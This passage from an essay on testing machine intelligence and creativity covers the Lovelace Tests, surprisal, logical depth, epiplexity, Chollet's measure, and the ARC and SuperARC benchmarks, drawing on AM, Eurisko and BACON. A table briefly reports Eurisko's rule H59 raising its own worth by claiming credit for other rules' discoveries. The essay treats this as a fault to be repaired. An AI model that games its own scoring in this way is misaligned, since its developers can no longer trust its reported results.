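Lenat and Feigenbaum thought intelligence was so poorly understood that researchers should put their ideas into programs, run them, and revise the ideas when the results were unexpected. Such an experiment is informative only if the program can surprise the experimenter. A program that cannot do so may be useful engineering, but at worst it is a device "masquerading as an experiment".

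Lenat and Feigenbaum's example of a bad experiment was PUP5, an early program of Lenat's that wrote other programs. It was bound to produce the one program he had built it to produce, so he learned nothing about intelligence from its success. In response, he designed AM without a particular target, and he and Feigenbaum reported that it produced hundreds of surprises.

PUP5 was almost certain to succeed whether or not its methods were any good, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. AM could have produced nothing of interest, so its results were more informative. Lenat and Feigenbaum's rule identifies experiments worth doing, but an unexpected result may count for or against the program's intelligence. They had expected computing time to limit Eurisko, and were surprised to conclude that its real limit was a lack of everyday knowledge.

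### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), turned Lovelace's remark into a test. They thought the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encouraged programmers to fool the judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they called Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because carelessness, limited ability and hardware errors could explain the surprises he described.

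Under their test, an artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

1. A produces an output o.
2. A produces o by processes it can repeat, so the output is not a fluke caused by a hardware error.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

In a conference paper from the same year, *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, Bringsjord made the third condition more precise. H must be unable to explain the output by using A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. H may freeze the system, inspect its parts and spend months or even a year or two looking for an explanation.

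Bringsjord applied the test to Brutus, a story generator that he and Ferrucci had spent years building. Research had shown that bizarre images hold readers' attention, so Brutus had a list of bizarre modifiers and a template that joined a noun phrase and a verb phrase to the word "like", a bizarre modifier and a suitable noun. One result was "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." A reader might find this inventive, but Brutus failed the test because its makers could explain the sentence by pointing to the list and the template. This verdict seems right, because people had supplied the material that made the sentence striking.

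His other example is harder to accept. He imagined that mathematicians had struggled for decades to settle whether a formula followed from some axioms, and that a theorem prover called Otter then found a proof. He concluded that Otter would fail too, because its designer would know the axioms, the search method and the rules of inference, and could explain the output perfectly. But the makers had tried to find the result and failed, so they had not supplied it in any ordinary sense.

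The same difficulty affects every system built on explicit logic. An inference engine can print the assertions and rules behind each answer, so its makers can always explain the output. Such a system would fail the test even if it outperformed every scientist. A neural network is more likely to pass because nobody can read its weights, but that does not make it more intelligent. If researchers found a way to read the weights, the network could go from passing to failing without changing.

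*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) repeats the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. On this view, a system that learns would also fail, because its designer could work out what data would lead to that output.

A defender of the test could require an explanation to be more than a list of steps. *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (Wolfram, 2018) describes a computer's proof that a single short axiom is enough to generate ordinary propositional logic. Anyone can check each step, but Wolfram asks why the result is true. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he explains that long proofs found this way tend to be hard to read, partly because they lack the higher-level ideas that people organise proofs around.

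If H has to understand why a result is true, a logical system could pass by producing a proof of this kind. But a system that found a short, illuminating proof of the same theorem would fail despite giving the better explanation, because its makers would understand it.

### Riedl's replacement

Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test does not depend on whether the makers can explain the output. It has these conditions:

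- The agent must create something of a chosen type, such as a story or a painting.
- The creation must meet a set of constraints that people can state in ordinary language.
- A human evaluator chooses the type and the constraints, and judges whether the creation satisfies them.
- A human referee confirms that the task is not unrealistic for an average person.

Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens must kidnap the boy and a talking cat must help the girl save the world. The first challenge has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the agent fails. Its score is the round in which it first fails, averaged across evaluators. If it fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators, its score is 6. Riedl calls this the average number of challenges passed, but the agent passed only 3, 5 and 7, an average of 5.

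This test is fairer to symbolic systems, because an agent isn't penalised for showing its reasoning. It also makes better use of surprise, since a sceptical evaluator can choose constraints they expect the agent to fail, and so commit to a prediction before seeing the result.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, objects that the test needs a huge amount of human work. The test also has no pass mark, and the creations need only be as good as an unskilled person's. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), a paper on AI-generated art, therefore treats it as a test of human-level intelligence. To test for superhuman ability, the referee would have to allow tasks that the best experts cannot do, and the evaluator would need a way to check the answers.

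### Why surprise is cheap

Stephen Wolfram's experiments with very simple programs show how little it takes to surprise someone. His Rule 30 works on a row of cells, each either black (1) or white (0). The new colour of a cell depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
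| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

After many more rows, parts of the pattern look random. Wolfram recalls in *Picture This* that this astonished him when he printed a large picture in June 1984, because he had assumed that complex results needed complex rules. He had already published small versions of the picture without noticing anything remarkable. He argues that nobody can expect to work out the pattern after a million steps much faster than by running them all, a property he calls computational irreducibility.

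Eight binary digits specify the whole rule, and nobody would call it intelligent. A program can easily be unpredictable without being useful. In 1950 Turing described a similar case, a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that returned another number when given any sixteen-digit number. He defied anyone to predict its outputs for untried numbers by studying earlier ones.

The cause of a surprise therefore matters more than how strong it feels. AM, Eurisko and Rule 30 provide examples of four causes:

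| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | Eurisko's rule H59 reached a worth of 999 by taking credit for other rules' discoveries | Repair the fault and run the program again |
| A calculation too long to follow | The pattern produced by Rule 30 | See whether the result is useful for anything |
| The makers' ignorance | AM's numbers with unusually many divisors, which Ramanujan had already defined | Ask experts and search earlier work |
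| A new idea that proves useful | Eurisko's preference for many small ships over a few huge ones | Try the idea on problems that played no part in finding it |

A surprising result can have several of these causes at once. A long calculation can lead to a useful idea, and a fault can expose a possibility that nobody had considered. AM's discovery was new to Lenat and to AM, so it was some evidence of ability, but other people already knew it. Surprising the best experts is much stronger evidence of superhuman ability than surprising the system's makers.

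### Surprise and originality

Delacroix argues that Turing changed the subject when he replaced Lovelace's word "originate" with "surprise". A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise people who know how clever the friend is. A mother often cannot predict what her toddler will do, but that does not make everything the toddler does original.

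She separates trivial surprises, which only reveal a mistaken prediction, from those that make people revise their understanding. She also asks whether an attempt to be original helped to cause the surprise. Such an attempt requires understanding what other people expect, because the result must challenge their expectations and still make sense to them. She thinks someone has originated something only if it has a future, for example by starting a new artistic or intellectual practice.

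Delacroix's main example is AlphaGo, a program that combined neural networks with search to play the board game Go. In a 2016 match it played move 37, whose value no expert had anticipated. Experts had to reconsider their strategy, so the surprise was not trivial. But she holds that the experts originated the new understanding, because they recognised what the move meant, while AlphaGo had only chosen one of the many moves the rules allowed.

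Robert J. Marks made a blunter objection when he interviewed Bringsjord for Mind Matters (2020). He said AlphaGo had been trained to play Go, which was exactly what its programmers had designed it to do. That is true of its goal, but the programmers could not have chosen its moves, since they were much weaker players.

Delacroix is right that surprise and originality are different, but her argument is weaker against surprise as evidence of ability. To play Go better than people, AlphaGo did not need to understand why its move would impress them, and a machine that found cures for diseases would be just as useful if doctors had to work out why the cures mattered. Her requirement that an original result have a future helps here, because people can check whether anyone goes on using a discovery.

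### Recording predictions beforehand

People easily misremember what they expected, so they should record their predictions before they run a program. They can then measure how unexpected the result was by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A result with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

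A high surprisal does not by itself show that a program did well. Any sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 100 bits, because every sequence is equally improbable. Makers who know so little that they consider 1,000 possible results equally likely will record about 10 bits whichever one occurs.

Comparing two hypotheses solves this problem. The surprisal of a result under the first hypothesis minus its surprisal under the second is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the second.

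Suppose that some engineers have built a symbolic program to design aircraft wings. They want to know whether it is a superhuman reasoner about wings or an ordinary search that tries many designs in a simulator and keeps the best. They prepare a first task, and then a second with different materials and too little time for much searching. Before running the program, they write down how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. The probabilities here are invented:

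| Result | Probability if ordinary search | Probability if superhuman reasoner | Surprisal if ordinary search | Surprisal if superhuman reasoner | Evidence for superhuman reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not beat the best human design on the first task | 70% | 35% | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | −1 bit |
| Beats it on the first task only | 24% | 24% | 2.1 bits | 2.1 bits | 0 bits |
| Beats it on both tasks | 5% | 40% | 4.3 bits | 1.3 bits | 3 bits |
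| Produces nothing usable because of a fault | 1% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |

The fault is the most surprising result, but it is not evidence for either hypothesis. Beating the best human design on both tasks has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the superhuman hypothesis. If the engineers had given that hypothesis a 10% chance and ordinary search the other 90%, this result would raise the 10% to about 47%. Failure on the first task would instead lower it to about 5%.

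Delacroix describes another measure, Bayesian surprise, which depends on how much a result changes someone's beliefs. The fault would have high surprisal but no Bayesian surprise, because it wouldn't change the engineers' beliefs about the question they are asking. *Creativity and Machine Learning* lists a measure of creativity that uses Bayesian surprise, but people must first decide which features of a creation to measure. The engineers also had to choose their categories. If they had done so after seeing the wing, they could have described almost any result as an improbable success.

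### Telling a reasoner from a search

Ordinary search can be superhuman at a narrow task if a computer can test ideas quickly enough. It is much less useful when each test is a year-long medical trial. Evidence of general ability should therefore show that a system can find good ideas without trying enormous numbers of bad ones.

Turing saw that the important difference between logical systems is how they choose their next step. At each stage, the rules permit a very large number of valid steps. He wrote that the choices among them make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both may be equally sound. Suppose two programs find the same 20-step proof, one after trying 100 steps and the other after trying 10 million. The proof may surprise their makers equally, but the first program has shown much better judgement about where to look.

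A symbolic system can record every step it tries. This openness makes it fail the Lovelace Test, but it also lets the system's makers count the steps. A low count does not prove superior reasoning, because the makers may have supplied heuristics that suit the problem. They should test the system on problems they did not have in mind when they wrote it, and compare it with a simple search program given the same knowledge and computing time. If the simple program usually finds the same answer, that answer is poor evidence of superior reasoning, even if it surprised people.

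It also matters whether one discovery leads to others. Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could build a whole theory from an idea it was given. AM and Eurisko produced many surprises, but they found fewer good new results over time.

### How surprising was Eurisko's fleet?

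Nobody recorded probabilities before the 1981 Traveller tournament, so nobody can calculate the surprisal of Eurisko's winning fleet. The closest thing to a forecast came from the game's designers, who had concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best. By that standard, a fleet of 96 mostly slow ships was very surprising. But the other finalist had also moved away from the conventional design, so human players could come up with the idea too. Lenat's own surprise is weak evidence because he had never played the game.

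The fleet's main features surprised people for different reasons. The preference for many small ships was a useful idea that contradicted expert advice. Giving a ship 101 crew members when it needed 99 exploited a consequence of the written rules, the sort of thing Turing said people overlook. Eurisko found the unhittable ship by accident. Eurisko would nevertheless fail the Lovelace Test, since Lenat could explain the designs from its heuristics and the battles it had simulated.

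Eurisko clearly did not try every possible ship design. It ran for 1,300 hours, and each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so it could have run at most about 39,000 battles, and perhaps only 2,600. Even if each of a ship's roughly 50 features had only two settings, there would be about 10^15 possible designs.

But a much simpler program could also avoid trying every design, by making small changes to its best fleet and keeping the versions that won. Researchers could give such a program the same rules, starting fleet and number of battles as Eurisko. If it usually found an equally good fleet, the 1981 victory would show more about weaknesses in the game than about Eurisko's heuristics. Lenat also helped Eurisko daily, which complicates the comparison.

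The 1982 win is closer to success on both of the wing designers' tasks, because most of Eurisko's general heuristics remained useful after the rules changed. However, Eurisko could search again under the new rules, while the wing program had little time to search again on its second task. The likelihood ratio for the win should therefore be well below the 8 in that example.

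## Whether a system yields more information than was put in

Surprise depends on how much a system's makers happened to know. Another proposed test compares what the system finds out for itself with what its makers gave it:

output-to-input information ratio = information the system finds out ÷ information its makers supplied

The makers' contribution includes code, rules, data and corrections, such as Lenat's morning edits to Eurisko. If they put in more information than they get back, they might as well have written the answers themselves. A ratio of information out to information in that is well above 1 would suggest that the system does much of the reasoning itself. If the ratio keeps rising as the system grows, that would suggest it has begun to learn on its own, as Lenat expected of Cyc. But there is no standard formula for the ratio, and the result depends heavily on what counts as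 information.

The computer scientist Ross Quinlan's "gain ratio" is a different measure, used in building decision trees, which classify cases by asking a series of questions. It divides how much a question reduces uncertainty about the right class by how finely the question splits the cases. This stops a program from favouring questions such as "What is the patient's ID number?", which separate past cases perfectly but don't help with new ones.

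### Why plain information cannot grow

The obvious measure of information is Kolmogorov complexity, but then no deterministic program can pass the test. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a fixed constant. The reason is simple. One way to produce the output is to run the program on the input, so a description of those two is also a description of the output. The ratio can therefore barely exceed 1, no matter what the program discovers. A human physicist would fail too, if thought is computable and the account includes everything she has inherited and observed.

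A system can exceed the limit by printing random coin tosses, but the output is useless. If the tosses count as input, the ratio of output information to input information falls back to about 1, and if they don't, a noise generator scores higher than any scientist.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use AlphaZero to illustrate the problem. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, yet the trained network was large and played better than any person. Standard information theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. It seems to imply the same about mathematicians who derive theorems from axioms, and about any inference engine.

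An older measure called sophistication excludes noise by counting only the complexity of the simplest set of which the output is a typical member. For coin tosses, that set is just "all sequences of this length", so they score very low. But sophistication still assumes unlimited computing time, so anything that a short program could eventually produce counts as simple. It is also hard to use, because a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that a formal system cannot prove that any particular sequence has a sophistication above a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues put this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

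### Counting the work

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the work needed to produce an object, which he calls logical depth (Bennett, 2012, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*). An object is d-deep, with a significance of s bits, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any quick explanation of a deep object must therefore include at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions.

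An object can also be deep relative to another, which means that every near-shortest program for computing the first from the second takes a long time to run. Suppose someone multiplies two 150-digit prime numbers. A short program can recover the smaller prime by trying every possible divisor, but it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. A fast program could contain the answer, but it would be about 500 bits longer. Unless there is a program that is both short and fast, the prime is deep relative to the product, even though the product determines it completely.

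This suggests that a better test of a logical system is how deep its theorems are relative to its axioms. The test is hard to cheat because, by Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones. Wasted computation doesn't add depth either, because a program of similar length could produce the same output faster.

Two of Bennett's other ideas fit symbolic AI well. He calls an object ambitious if it sets off a long calculation that eventually ends. Such an object contains no evidence that anyone has done the calculation, and may be random. A knowledge base is similar before anyone runs the inference engine on it. He calls an object wise if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. A good mathematical theory is like this, because it makes many hard problems easy.

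Depth alone is not enough, because a long and pointless calculation can produce a deep result. The millionth row of Wolfram's Rule 30 would be deep if there is no shortcut to computing it. Wisdom is closer to what we want from a discovery, but somebody has to decide which families of objects are interesting. In practice, people can prove with exponential effort that an object is deep, but they can't prove that one is shallow. A sceptic could therefore never use depth to prove that a system's results were trivial.

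### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues start instead from an observer with limited computing time. They consider every program that could serve as a model of some data within the time limit, and choose the one that makes this total as small as possible:

total = length of the model + expected length of the data once the model is known

The data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the winning model. The other part is what still looks random to that observer.

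For example, suppose a simple rule produces a million bits from a known starting state, and the observer has three possible models. The figures are invented:

| Model | Length of model | Data left unexplained | Total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits | Little |
| Describes common shapes in the data and how they interact | 20,000 bits | 600,000 bits | 620,000 bits | Moderate |
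| Runs the original rule | 300 bits | 0 bits | 300 bits | Very long |

An observer with a moderate amount of time would choose the second model, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits, even though the rule that made the data is only 300 bits long. By this measure, an observer can learn more bits from a deterministic process than its program contains, which is impossible under the plain measure.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on simple cellular automata. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced a regular pattern that the models learned almost at once, so it had little epiplexity. Rule 30, the rule that astonished Wolfram, had almost none because its output looked random and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of order and disorder, and the models kept improving as they trained, so it had by far the most epiplexity of the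 three.

In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence, which the program never did. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first, while a reader has to infer who it was. The result is a good reply to the claim that a system trained on human work can never exceed the people who produced it. But it shows only that a model can learn a skill that the program that generated its data didn't use, which is far from superhuman ability.

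Epiplexity is an awkward measure of discovery because it can fall when a model performs better. In a further test with Rule 54, a model that predicted the final row directly acquired more structure as its computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better. It had probably learned the simple underlying rule, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data. But great scientific discoveries often replace a long list of regularities with a short law, so a ratio based on epiplexity could give a lower score to the system that understood more.

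Epiplexity also doesn't measure usefulness. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Working back from the position to the moves was harder and produced more epiplexity. Models trained that way were much better at judging which side was ahead than models given the moves first, but only about as good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a great deal of structure unrelated to the task someone cares about.

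The input side of the ratio also remains a problem. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of a risk model that learns about crises from a simulator. The simulated prices can teach the model a lot if it has to work out the pattern itself. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. The makers of a symbolic system usually supply rules as well as examples, so they need to say exactly which rules the system already had.

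### AM's account

Lenat published enough figures about AM for a rough calculation in simpler units. According to Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, AM started with 115 concepts and 243 heuristics, or 358 items. In its longest run it defined 200 new concepts, about half of them reasonable. He also counted about 30,000 "micro-discoveries", by multiplying 300 old and new concepts by 10 newly filled entries each and 10 items per entry. His thesis rated only 25 discoveries as very good. The ratio depends almost entirely on which of these figures goes on top:

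| What counts as a discovery | Number | Ratio to the 358 items supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Very good concepts | 25 | 0.07 |
| Reasonable new concepts | about 100 | 0.28 |
| All new concepts | 200 | 0.56 |
| Micro-discoveries | 30,000 | 84 |

The highest ratio is misleading because it compares small items with large ones. A micro-discovery might be one more example of a prime number, while a heuristic was a piece of advice that AM could use hundreds of times. The lower ratios can understate what AM produced, since one concept, such as prime numbers, may be worth more than the rules that led to it.

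Lenat was more interested in how often AM reused its heuristics. His later rule of thumb was that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. The two ways of counting these contributions must agree:

discoveries × heuristics per discovery = heuristics × discoveries per heuristic

The two 24s cancel out, leaving one discovery per heuristic. AM's 243 heuristics should therefore have led to about 243 discoveries, close to the 200 concepts it defined. If this relationship held generally, people would have to double the number of heuristics to double the number of discoveries, and the system would never achieve runaway growth on its own.

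The figures are too rough to support such a law. In 1982 Lenat wrote that each micro-discovery used 20 to 50 heuristics and that a typical heuristic helped with several hundred micro-discoveries. If those numbers were 35 and 300, AM would have made about 2,100 discoveries, or nearly nine per heuristic. For AM to make 30,000 discoveries, the average heuristic would have had to contribute to more than 4,000 of them. The mismatch might mean that a few very general heuristics were used so often that they raised the average far above the typical number.

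Lenat inferred that the heuristics must "in some sense" have encoded the discoveries, though not in a way that was obvious even in hindsight. He estimated that AM's language allowed about 100^20 definitions of 20 words, with 100 possible concepts for each word. Specifying one of them takes about 133 bits. Reasonable concepts are a negligible fraction of that space, yet almost half of AM's proposals were reasonable. The heuristics had therefore already excluded nearly all the bad ideas, which was a large part of what Lenat supplied.

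AM also benefited from being written in Lisp, a language close to mathematics. Lenat wrote that McCarthy had built this closeness into the language. Part of AM's input therefore came from someone who had never worked on the program, and a count of AM's concepts and heuristics leaves that part out.

The trend during a run is better evidence than any total, because it depends less on the choice of units. When AM reached number theory, it produced a steeply rising proportion of useless definitions, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The same thing happened soon after Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, though geometry heuristics delayed it. AM was getting less and less from what Lenat had supplied, whereas a self-educating system should get more as it runs.

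Eurisko's reported figures look better. Lenat reported that people had written 25 more heuristics about heuristics since its development, while Eurisko had produced more than 300, or more than 12 for each one people added. This ratio leaves out the heuristics Eurisko started with, the special language Lenat's team built for it and all their corrections. It also gives every new heuristic equal weight, although Lenat thought only a few of those from Eurisko's work on mathematics were worth much.

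### The data that BACON received

Input can also hide in the choice of data. BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s, looked for scientific laws in tables of numbers. One of its successes was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). This simplified example shows how it worked:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
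|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON has a few general heuristics. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays constant, it reports a law. Here D and P rise together, so it computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is always 1.

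Although the heuristics contain nothing about planets, the people who prepared the table had already supplied information by choosing the two columns that matter. Suppose an astronomer had recorded 50 quantities for each planet, including its brightness and colour. There are 1,225 ways to choose two of them, so choosing the right pair supplies about 10 bits. If the possible laws multiply or divide powers of D and P no higher than the fourth, there are at most 32 formulas to search, so finding the right one supplies at most 5 bits. In this example, the people who prepared the table contributed about twice as much information as the program that found the law.

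Even this understates how much the astronomers contributed. They couldn't observe a planet's distance from the Sun directly, so they had to calculate it from observations made on a moving Earth, using a theory that put the Sun at the centre. They also had to think of comparing that distance with the planet's period. A fairer test would give the program the original observations, including their errors and irrelevant details, and count any help it received in choosing among them.

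### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed the best-known formula of this kind in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [task weight × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

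Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution missing from the shortest program that does well in training. The task weight reflects how valuable the task is and how much skill it requires. The full formula also averages over the different training curricula a system might receive.

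Under Chollet's measure, if two systems reach the same skill at the same task but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and twice as much experience, that system gets half the score. The Legg–Hutter measure scores success regardless of how a system achieved it. Chollet's approach suits symbolic AI better than it may seem, because people can at least list the rules in a knowledge base, while a neural network's prior knowledge is much harder to identify.

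Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Chollet defined its terms using Kolmogorov complexity. The formula also leaves out computing time, so a system that reasons well and one that tries every possibility could get the same score.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet therefore created a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. Chollet tried to equalise priors by using only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. He limited experience by making each puzzle different and keeping some secret.

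Explicit program search won the first public contest in 2020. The winner wrote a set of grid operations by hand, and his program tried combinations of them until one fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the secret puzzles, at a time when the language model GPT-3 solved none. All the contest's entries combined would have solved about half, which suggested that many of the puzzles could be solved by brute force.

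Neural networks later overtook it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. These results show the change up to early 2026:

| Date | Version | Entry | Type | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | Symbolic | about 20% | not published |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | Neural | 88% | about $4,500 |
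| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Neural | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, NVARC | Neural | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | Hybrid | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Neural | 54% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Neural | 84.6% | $13.62 |

Poetiq's system counts as a hybrid because a language model wrote programs and revised them based on their results on the examples. The system did as well as GPT-5.2 Pro but cost about twice as much. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions and compares how many actions systems and people need. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but leading models had also scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 at first, less than a year before Deep Think's result.

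These scores measure skill, and they would rank the systems as Chollet's formula does only if the systems had similar priors and experience, which they don't. The 2020 winner built operations into his system that he had chosen after studying the public puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on an enormous amount of text and on most of the public training puzzles. Cost per puzzle doesn't account for these differences, because it covers only the computing done during the test. The results are strong evidence that neural networks can solve unfamiliar puzzles and that a modest set of hand-written operations is not enough, but they don't show which kind of system gets more out of what it is given.

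### SuperARC

A more recent test, SuperARC, also draws on Kolmogorov complexity. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues object that ARC depends on puzzles chosen by people, which can leak into training data. They argue that intelligence requires compression, meaning that a system must find a short program that reproduces what it has observed and predicts what comes next. Hector Zenil, who leads the project, told Nautilus in an interview for *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the history of science is a history of compression, in which physicists replace long lists of observations with short laws.

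The main test gives a language model 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct answer falls into one of three classes. It may copy out the sequence, list the positions of the 1s, or do something more sophisticated. The score is

score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of sophisticated answers, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that copy. Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answers in that class compress the sequences. Some of the results were:

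| System | Sophisticated | Lists positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini (version not given) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

CTM/BDM, the winner, is a method that Zenil and others developed earlier. CTM runs a huge number of tiny programs and records how often each short output appears. Outputs that appear often tend to have short programs. BDM cuts a longer sequence into blocks, looks up each block's complexity in CTM's table, and adds the bits needed to record how many times the block appears. A 10-bit block that appears eight times counts as 13 bits, because recording the number of repeats takes only 3 more.

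Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call this method hybrid, or neurosymbolic, because it combines program search with statistics. But it contains no neural network, so it is closer to pure symbolic AI than AlphaGeometry is. If its victory were convincing, it would be unusually good evidence for explicit methods.

However, the test strongly favours CTM/BDM. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used it to rank the sequences by complexity and to measure how well each answer compressed them, then entered it as a competitor. They write that it "would achieve" perfect scores and that it excels "by design". Their results list it in the same row as AIXI, which no computer can run. The test's definition of success nearly guarantees CTM/BDM a perfect score, so the score provides almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio near 1).

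They also left out 90 sequences of ordinary whole numbers, on which the language models did much better, reasoning that the models had probably memorised many well-known sequences along with their formulas. This is a reasonable concern, but CTM has a memory too, a table that took a great deal of computing to prepare. In Bennett's terms, the table stores work already done, and a fair account would include it in the input.

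A separate test of prediction doesn't settle the matter either. Three neural networks designed for forecasting were tested on predicting the last digit of binary sequences with a simple hidden structure. The best was right 70% of the time and the other two about half the time, no better than guessing. CTM/BDM was again the standard of comparison and had identified which sequences were simple. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also suggest that their approach can predict sequences of any complexity, but no method can do better than chance on fair coin tosses.

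The language models' low scores are more informative than the winner's high one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues point out that the models failed on short sequences, where BDM's estimates are most accurate, and that the failures were too broad to depend on fine differences in complexity. The scores also changed little when the researchers resampled the 100 sequences. These results are reasonable evidence that the models, given a very plain prompt, were bad at writing compact formulas for unfamiliar strings of digits.

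This result is poor evidence of the language models' general ability. The newest models got every answer wrong, although copying each sequence would have counted as correct and earned a score of about 0.008. They probably attempted real formulas and made mistakes, so the scoring placed them below models that hadn't attempted any. Nautilus opened its interview with Zenil by describing an amateur who had used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem open for 60 years. Zenil attributed such successes partly to the symbolic tools now connected to language models, but he also said the deep-learning school was "more right than I believed at the beginning".

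Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that AI can make further progress only by combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Their mathematics doesn't establish this, because it links good prediction to good compression without showing which kind of machine will find the shortest programs in a realistic amount of time. Neural networks compress many kinds of data very well, which is why Finzi and colleagues used them to estimate epiplexity. A more convincing trial would let people with no stake in any method choose the sequences and the scoring rule, and give every entrant the same amount of computation, including any used to build tables or train networks.

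## Whether a system can reason by analogy

A written rule covers only the cases its conditions describe. Analogy lets a system apply knowledge to a case no rule covers, which is one reason Lenat wanted Cyc to have a large store of common sense to draw on. If a symbolic system could make good analogies by itself, its knowledge would extend beyond the statements its makers entered.

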